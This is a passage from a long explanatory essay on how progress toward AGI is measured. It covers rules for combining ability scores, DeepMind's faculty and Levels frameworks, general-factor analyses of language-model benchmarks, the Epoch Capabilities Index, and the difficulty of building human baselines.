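| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 27 | 57 | 58 |
| Coherence measure | 7 | 24 | about 48 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The exact value is 0, since a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati also uses an average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current total, but this hardly affects the coherence measure.

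One more memory point would double GPT-5's coherence and lift its geometric mean from 0 to 49. The strict rules therefore depend heavily on whether the weakest score is exactly zero, which is where this test is least precise. A model scores zero if it passes none of the tests, even if it has some of the ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the memory scores as "near 0%". As Stevens's scales imply, a geometric mean needs a true zero, which a score of zero on this test is not.

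Fourati's evidence for the coherence measure is that it agrees with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's coherence of 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's coherence of 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent it scored on a hard set of language puzzles. But two low numbers can be close by chance, and the agreement with ARC-AGI-2 probably didn't last. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year after GPT-5's release, but if it still scores zero for memory storage, its coherence would be below 40 per cent even with perfect scores for everything else.

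The choice between the rules depends on what "general" means. If it means how much of the human range a system covers, the ordinary average is the natural rule. It suits a manager who can give a machine the tasks it does well and keep the rest for people. If "general" means able to take over from a person in any mental task, the lowest score is closer, because a task that needs the missing ability will go wrong however good the other abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards this second meaning when they compare a mind with an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores for separate abilities.

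The strict rules assume that every ability on the list is essential. A person born deaf would get no points for auditory processing, so both the geometric mean and the lowest score would be 0, but this does not mean that the person lacks general intelligence. Deaf people can communicate by sign language and in writing, which is much like the compensation that Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion in machines. A lack of lasting memory is harder to work around, so a strict rule might be justified for memory, though it is not for hearing.

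One sensible compromise is to require a minimum score in the few abilities that nothing else can replace, and to average the rest. Each minimum would need its own justification. A system with ten perfect scores gets 100 under every rule, so the choice of rule doesn't change what counts as an AGI by this definition, but it does change how far GPT-5 was from being one, from 43 points to the full 100.

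### Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not combining the scores. Their March 2026 framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

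This list overlaps with the earlier one but emphasizes different abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, planning is worth 1 point out of 100, and understanding what other people believe or want is worth 2. In DeepMind's framework, planning is a main part of one faculty and social understanding is the core of another. Speed is worth 10 points in *A Definition of AGI* but isn't a faculty in DeepMind's framework. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

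The proposed test has three steps. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent all adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile, which might place a system at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 3rd in learning.

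Scoring machines by percentile against a sample of people addresses a weakness in the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. A percentile is calculated from the sample's results, whereas a pass mark of 85 per cent on a set of questions is chosen by the test's designers.

A machine that scored above the median in all ten faculties would be a better all-rounder than most of the people it was compared with. Burnell and colleagues suggest that such a machine would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken alone, but few people are above the median in everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be. They are related, so the real share is larger, but it must still be well below half.

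The framework is still mostly a plan. The three systems profiled in the paper are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in their coverage of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries were due by 16 April 2026 and results on 1 June.

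In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, who won one of the executive functions prizes, describes an entry called Turn Bench, which consists of eight variants of two simple games. In the farm game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the target changes partway through. In the battle game, the player has to discover which creatures beat which others, and those relationships may later reverse. In one farm game, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote that it had made a critical mistake by starting a farm that it couldn't finish in time. It then decided to finish the farm anyway and lost its chance to recover.

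Many people have made the same error with a house renovation, but Turn Bench can't show how common the error is because only five people tested the games. All five found the battle games easy. The framework requires a large, representative sample, so Turn Bench provides the tasks for a profile but not the percentiles. zxsimon also doubts that success in the games predicts success in real work.

### The Levels of AGI grid

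Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, by Morris and colleagues, ranks systems by performance and classifies each as narrow or general. The table gives the levels above "no AI", with examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance compared with skilled adults | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
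| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. A system needn't be conscious, have a body or be in use to reach a level. A ban on robot doctors, for example, wouldn't change how well a robot can diagnose. But the general column requires a system to learn new skills, so a model that forgets every new skill overnight is hard to classify.

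The grid's main advantage is that it separates two claims that people often confuse, that a system is better than any human and that it is general. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, and ChatGPT was arguably general in 2023, but no system was both. The grid's weakness is that it has only two degrees of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that two are too few and proposed five in 2025, according to *Defining AI Agents*. The grid classes both a program that can play every board game and one that can play only chess as narrow, although the first is clearly closer to being general.

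Google DeepMind's latest published placement seems to be the one from September 2023, which is far too old to describe current systems. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by a group that includes Legg, still treats human-level AGI as a future milestone, possibly a decade or less away, but doesn't assign current systems a level. Today's best models would surely rank above "Emerging" on many written tasks. Whether they reach "Competent" on most tasks depends on which tasks are included, which the grid doesn't specify.

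### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

All three schemes compare machines with people, and the first two borrow their categories from human psychology. An IQ test is useful because its results predict how well people do on other tasks. Psychologists know from testing many people that someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards will probably also follow a complicated argument well, because both need working memory. This link may not hold for a language model, which has the digits in its input as text and doesn't have to make an effort to remember them.

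GPT-4's scores show how the link can fail. It got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. That combination would be very unusual in a person, because human reasoning relies on working memory. Either GPT-4 had humanlike working memory but couldn't reason with it, or the working memory test measured something else.

A machine's failure can also reflect something other than the ability being tested. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that the models did much worse. People would hardly notice the difference, but a larger grid gives a model much more text to process. The puzzles, which test whether people can find the rule, partly tested whether the models could handle a long input, so a low score was weak evidence that the models couldn't reason.

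Hendrycks and colleagues reply to part of this objection. Because companies sometimes train on questions very similar to those in a test, they tell testers to reword the questions or use new ones. They also treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient, and expect testers to use the best tests available at the time. They hope that testing narrow abilities separately will stop a system from using one strength to compensate for a weakness elsewhere.

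These precautions deal well with memorised answers but less well with a deeper problem. A model that still answers correctly after the tester rewords the question has a reliable skill, but nobody has shown that this skill supports other skills as it does in people. Khoja and Hiscott themselves explain models' trouble with visual puzzles by saying that the models see badly but reason well, which shows that separating the abilities is harder than listing them.

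Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart. For example, machines can already read text without having to see it. To account for these differences, they propose using several tasks with different formats for each faculty and revising the list as evidence comes in. They also admit that researchers haven't yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. zxsimon notes that decades of research link human test results to success at work, but little such research exists for language models.

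The seriousness of the objection depends on how the score is used. Someone who asks a machine to remember a shopping list cares whether it does, so a failed memory test is informative whatever the mechanism. Using the AGI score as a checklist of things that educated adults can do and a machine can or can't requires no theory of machine minds. But Hendrycks and colleagues present the ten scores as measures of underlying abilities. That stronger claim needs evidence from machines themselves, starting with whether models that do well on one of these abilities also do well on the others.

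## Whether machine abilities rise together, as human ones do

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and this is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, contributed to people's scores on all mental tests.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree. It is 1 if they line up perfectly, about 0 if one does not help predict the other, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the pattern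 a positive manifold. They have found one in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

If scores on different tests are positively correlated across language models, as they are across people, a tester who knows how well a model programs can make a fair guess at how well it answers history questions. Summarizing each model with a single score would then lose little information.

### How one number summarises many tests

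Suppose 100 people take five tests. An analyst subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and the five variances add up to 5. The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the five scores that spreads people out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger spread. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by 5 is the share of the variance that it explains. The share is 20 per cent if the tests are unrelated and 100 per cent if they agree perfectly.

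The calculation is simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation r. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each of the K tests gets a weight of 1/√K. The variance of the sum is 1/K times the K separate variances of 1 plus K(K − 1) terms of size r, which comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance K gives

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K.

For five tests with correlations of 0.875, the first component explains (1 + 3.5) ÷ 5, or 90 per cent, of the variance. This share also depends on the number of tests. With correlations of 0.5, the first component explains 62.5 per cent of the variance in four tests but 54 per cent in twelve, so a higher percentage from a shorter set of tests doesn't always mean that abilities are more closely linked.

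### A summary or a cause

An analyst can extract a first component from any set of scores, but this doesn't show that anything in the test-takers corresponds to it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes the scores correlate. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later identified it with the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Supporters of psychological g point out that g predicts success in education and at work, and that values of g from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Both facts show that g is a good index, but an index can be useful without causing anything, just as a stock market index summarizes share prices without moving them.

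At least three theories explain the correlations without a general capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of the mind's many small, independent processes. If there were 1,000 of these and each test used a random half, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 processes. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, close to the average found in people.

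According to the mutualism theory of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. Reading teaches a child new words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is based on the fact that many kinds of test require some of the same processes, such as controlling one's attention. Someone who is weak in one of these processes will do worse on all the tests that require it.

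All these theories predict positive correlations, so finding a positive manifold in machines can't show which theory is right. The correlations may come from something all the models share, such as their basic design. But a company that improves its training text usually improves it for many subjects at once, which could raise scores in law and biology together even if neither skill helps the other.

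### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks, in what they believed was the first study of this kind. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, explained 82 per cent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting words, which suggests that these abilities do not always improve together.

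The study is now mainly of historical interest, and 29 models are too few for a reliable analysis of 27 tasks. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar factors. On the reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models scored above 3 and no others scored above 1.04. The factor may therefore partly describe whatever made those two unusual.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. The average correlation between 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge was 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. The researchers had expected four narrower factors under it, like the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but found only one, which combined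 reading with knowledge.

The general factor in models may look stronger than the human one partly because the tests were less varied. None involved shapes or space. The machine scores were also more reliable, since many of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions and a model doesn't get tired. But these reasons probably don't explain the whole difference. Verbal tests in a standard human IQ battery correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, and the models' average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests.

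Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it is intelligence. A person who has memorised a textbook may do well on the exam without being good at new problems, and psychologists would call that achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier argued that language models show more evidence of achievement than of intelligence, because intelligence tests need novel problems and developers train models on so much text that the problems may not be new to them. Ilić and Gignac left the question open, although Krakauer reports that their 591-model study reached Gignac and Szodorai's conclusion. Their statistics couldn't have settled it, since scores on different tests of memorised knowledge can correlate with each other as strongly as scores on tests of reasoning.

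Newer results also point to one main dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. The paper treats this as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Some of the variation left after removing the main dimension follows a pattern that Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names after Anthropic's Claude models.

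The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, takes the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that the studies don't yet meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, including a broad enough set of tests. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell's three factors correlated positively with one another, so a general factor could sit above them, as it does in people.

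### Krakauer's rise and fall

If companies are building models in increasingly different ways, the general factor should weaken over time. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores were available, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

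Krakauer then left out the science benchmark and divided the models into four periods. The fourth column below applies the equal-correlation formula to his average correlations.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share Krakauer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92% |
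| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The formula fits the first three periods almost exactly. In the last, the correlations were too uneven for it to work well.

Krakauer argues that all the scores rose together until early 2024 because companies used much the same method, training ever larger models on more data. Companies then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which do especially well at hard mathematics and science.

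### How much of the pattern survives scrutiny

A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so any sample covering several years will have high correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. He removed the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. All the correlations remained positive, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance on the five benchmarks. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

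Companies also release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones are usually better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this in 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from logic to detecting sarcasm. Controlling for the number of weights in each model lowered the average correlation between scores from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula, the first component would account for about 66 per cent of the variance before this adjustment and 51 per cent after it. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but scores still rise together among models of similar size.

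Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size, but his own results undermine this argument. In his standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the puzzles shared. When he added size and also adjusted the scores for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100, two large factors replaced it, with 41 and 36 per cent. The adjusted scores gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, when he left size out. The adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so how general the models look depends partly on how the analyst treats scores near the top and bottom of a test.

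Training data are harder to account for. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers try to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. A company that prepares for five famous tests may raise all five scores without making its model better at a sixth. Ilić and Gignac wanted to examine the effect of training data but couldn't get the information for enough models.

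The ceiling on each benchmark can have the opposite effect, making a general factor look weaker than it is. For example, models might rank identically on four tests, with a standard deviation of 15 points in their true scores on each test and 2 points in random error. The correlations between tests would then be 0.98, and the first component would explain 99 per cent of the variance. If better models then bunched near the top, reducing the standard deviation of true scores to 3 points, the correlations would drop to 0.69 and the first component's share to 77 per cent, even though the models still differed in only one way. Krakauer acknowledges that benchmarks become uninformative as scores approach the maximum, so part of the fall he found in 2024 may come from the tests rather than from specialisation.

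The final fall to 64 per cent is too uncertain to support much, because it rests on four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large the first component would be by chance. With seven models and four unrelated tests, it reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. With only four models, a share of around 60 per cent would be typical even for unrelated tests. Krakauer says the evidence for a second factor in this period is only suggestive. When he added the models in order of release instead of separating the periods, the first component never fell below 90 per cent on the four benchmarks, but the large differences between old and new models would hide a recent change.

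The fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, on all five benchmarks, is better evidence. Each period contains seven models with complete scores, and the later one lasted only six months, so progress over time can't explain much of it. But seven models is a small sample, and the ceiling could still have caused the fall.

Krakauer also thinks that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as models gaining knowledge at the expense of programming. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. But removing a general factor makes correlations negative even without trade-offs, because a model can then be above its own overall level on one test only by being below it on another. For five equally correlated tests, each remaining correlation would be −0.25, which is almost exactly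 the average that Krakauer found. Some correlations stayed positive, including those between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53). These pairs suggest that narrower abilities exist under the general one, though a sample of 19 models is too small to establish what they are.

### Why the general factor doesn't show how far machines are from people

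A correlation depends on how models differ from the average model, not on how good the average model is. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 in mathematics and 15, 25 and 35 in reading. The two tests correlate perfectly, so the first component explains all the variance. If three later models each score 60 points more than their predecessors on both tests, the correlation and the component stay the same. People who score 50 on both tests would be ahead of all the early models and behind all the later ones.

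Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless propose that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold, whatever the level of ability. Psychologists use "general intelligence" the same way, since people with low scores also have a level of g. But the early and late models in the example would then have AGI equally, which is not what most people want to know when they ask whether AGI has arrived. Krakauer similarly argues that a claim about a model approaching AGI should be a claim about correlations between benchmarks. But correlations describe a group of models, not a single one. A company could release a machine that matches people at everything without much changing the correlations among existing models.

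A strong general factor is also compatible with models being much better at some tasks than others. All of them could do well on university exams and badly at housework, yet rank in the same order on both. Factor analysis can miss the abilities in which machines are furthest behind people, because a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with any other test. *A Definition of AGI* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

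The machine studies cover mostly knowledge, reading, mathematics, programming and reasoning with text. Within that range, a model that does well on one test will probably do well on another, so it is reasonable to rank models by a single number. This gives some support to treating benchmark scores as signs of broader abilities, but only for a few of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. To put people into the same ranking, researchers would have to give them the same questions and check that the questions that are hard for machines are also hard for people.

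## Whether people and machines can share one scale

Exam boards have long had to compare people who answered different questions. A pupil who gets 60 per cent on a hard paper may be better than one who gets 80 per cent on an easy one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. If this works for pupils who sat different papers, it might also work for a person and a machine.

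### How item response theory works

A common formula for the chance P that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

- C is the test-taker's ability.
- D is the question's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, two more units raise it to 88 per cent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 per cent.

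Suppose Ana sits an easy paper and a medium one, and scores 88 and 50 per cent. Ben sits the medium paper and a hard one, and scores 73 and 27 per cent. We can treat each paper as a single question with a slope of 1, and put the medium paper at 0. Ana got half of it right, so she is also at 0, and the easy paper must be two units below her, at −2. Ben's scores put him at 1 and the hard paper at 2. The formula now predicts that Ana would score 12 per cent on the hard paper and Ben 95 per cent on the easy one. It can predict their scores on papers they did not sit only because they both sat the medium one.

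Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty puts Ana at 100, Ben at 101 and the hard paper at 102, but it changes no predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D. The exam results therefore don't show that Ana has no ability, as the first numbering implies, or that Ben is 1 per cent abler than she is, as the second implies. The scale has no true zero, so it can't support the claim that one test-taker is half as intelligent as another. The unit is arbitrary too, since doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also changes no predictions. Comparisons between differences hold on all of these numberings. Ben is always as far above Ana as the hard paper is above Ben, so this is an interval scale like Celsius.

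Even the equal steps depend on the choice of formula. Replacing each number with e raised to that number puts Ana at 1, Ben at 2.7 and the hard paper at 7.4. If the chance of success is now ability ÷ (ability + difficulty), every prediction stays the same, but the step from Ben to the hard paper is almost three times the step from Ana to Ben. No exam result could show which version has the true steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to both IQ and the best-known index of AI capability. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100, for example, needn't be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

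### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the formula to whole benchmarks, using the percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. Models that took several of them provide the link, as the medium paper did, so Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

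Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero and a unit, because shifting or rescaling the numbers left the fit unchanged. They put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense in language. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version. The current index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 was 35 to 46 per cent "more capable" than Claude on the old scale and is 15 per cent more capable on the new one, but neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where zero is set.

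A one-point difference on the index corresponds to a larger difference in score on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at 150 | 72% | 59% |
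| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |

Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.23 on ARC-AGI and by 1.08 on WeirdML. Epoch AI says a value means nothing on its own, but a rise of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index started, a rise of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a system could complete.

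In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra is therefore 16 points above GPT-5, a gap four-fifths as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An interval scale allows comparisons like this, and also comparisons of speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, estimates that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

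Small leads are less reliable. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in late 2025, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between Sol and Astra. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between pairs of models.

For their index, Ho and colleagues also assume that a single number can represent a model's capability. They accept that this is false, but defend it as the simplest assumption to try first. It works fairly well, as their predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

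### Where a person would go on the index

Epoch calculates the index from the scores of AI models only, but the same formula could be applied to a person. Suppose someone who can't program solves 80 per cent of the ARC-AGI puzzles and gets 5 per cent on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score alone would place this person at 152, slightly above GPT-5, while the WeirdML score alone would place them at 109, far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two benchmarks are equally difficult for models, so a model with such different scores on them would be very unusual. A fit to both scores would produce a number between 109 and 152, but that number would mostly depend on how many of the benchmarks required programming.

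The index measures how difficult questions are for models, so a person can share the scale only if the questions that are harder for models are also harder for people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that this is true if testers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite a 2024 study of simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which success fell as difficulty rose, following the usual logistic curve. But the enlarged ARC puzzles showed that difficulty doesn't always work the same way for models and people.

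Results from real work also make it hard to mark human level on the index with a single line. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the index. Epoch's employees would rank above every model on these tasks, but most of them would probably rank well below the models on graduate-level science questions. A human reference point is therefore possible for one kind of task and one kind of person, but a single "human level" line would be misleading.

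### Which people, and how they were tested

Even on a single benchmark, the human score is often the least reliable number in the comparison. Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in a 2025 paper that argued for more rigour and transparency. According to Romero and colleagues, such reviews have found problems including small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test sets for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

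A score from a small sample of people is imprecise. If seven out of ten people answer a question correctly, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent. A model that scores 80 per cent might therefore be better or worse than they are, but readers can't see this if a report gives only the 70 per cent figure.

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR) is a set of reasoning tests that anyone can use, and nearly 97,000 people took part in its original study. Their average age was 26, most were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a retired farmer in Indonesia would do.

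Comparisons with experts have a different problem, because the "human level" can combine the knowledge of several people. On GPQA, specialists average about 70 per cent on questions from their own fields, and Romero and colleagues report 85 to 88 per cent for leading models. No single person represents the human level on this test, since biologists answer the biology questions and physicists answer the physics questions. A model can therefore score far higher than any one person on the whole test and still be below the specialists' average.

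Mismatched tests can create a gap where there is none. If people answer 50 of a benchmark's questions and the models answer all 500, some of the difference in scores may come from the other 450. Incentives can do the same. ARC Prize's bonus for completed games gave its testers a reason to keep trying, but people who get the same pay whatever they do may click through a dull test. If boredom lowers their scores but not the model's, it will look like a difference in ability.

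A good human baseline also becomes outdated quickly. Once models saturate a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the old human scores don't apply to the new questions. Romero and colleagues therefore want to tie human baselines to question difficulty rather than to a particular benchmark. Testers could then estimate how people would do on a new benchmark without testing anyone.

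### Rating questions by what they demand

The starting point is ADeLe, a method Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. It rates each question separately on 18 demands. Five are kinds of knowledge, such as natural science or everyday customs. Others include logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds, and judging the limits of one's own knowledge. Two concern the task as a whole. One is how unusual the task is, and the other is its "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

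A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5 or more, by following written rules for each level, without access to any system's answers. A long but simple multiplication might get a high rating for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for social understanding. A tester can then find the highest level of each demand at which a system usually succeeds. Unlike the difficulties on Epoch's index, these ratings don't change when new models come out.

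The original ADeLe scales assumed that each level up makes success about ten times as rare in the world's population, but nobody had checked this against human results. Romero and colleagues tried to do so. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. At level 0 everyone succeeds. In base 10, a question that 1 person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, because 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10.

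They found that one base doesn't suit every demand. Success became about 5.1 times as rare with each level of knowledge and about 32 times as rare with each level of volume. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Base | Level of a question that 1 person in 1,000 can answer | People who can answer a level 3 question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (original assumption) | 3.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
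| 5.1 (knowledge) | 4.2 | 1 in 133 |
| 32 (volume) | 2.0 | 1 in about 33,000 |

Without this correction, a system at level 3 in both knowledge and long tasks would seem equally good at both, although far fewer people can match it on long tasks. Romero and colleagues report that, after the correction, current systems compare better with people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

Some of the bases are unreliable. For comprehension, the base was only 1.6, so about a tenth of the world's people could answer even a level 5 question. For social understanding, questions with higher ratings came out easier, probably because the data included few questions at levels 3 and 4. Romero and colleagues left out any question that needs a picture. Much of their data comes from school tests, which probably contain few questions that only 1 person in 1,000 can answer, so the top of the scale is mostly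 extrapolated.

### Using language models to stand in for humanity

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's people, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p, the share of all people alive in 2025 who would get a question right. In one example, 15-year-olds had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 per cent succeeded. The model receives the question, this percentage and a description of the pupils, and has to allow for schooling, forgetting, age and health in its estimate.

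Romero and colleagues could test the method only on a smaller problem. They gave a language model the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked it to predict the results of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the five models they tried were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when they assumed that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

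The models' predictions were less accurate for TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. The models had to predict the overall results from those of one country, and their average errors were 12 to 16 points. Three of the five models had larger errors than the 12.9 points obtained by using the country's own results as the prediction, without a language model.

The average also masks large differences between countries. In one group, which included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between predicted and actual results was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, no better than guessing. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works where a population resembles the models' training text, and present it as a useful measure of cultural distance.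 This is a serious fault in a scale based on the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the method works best.

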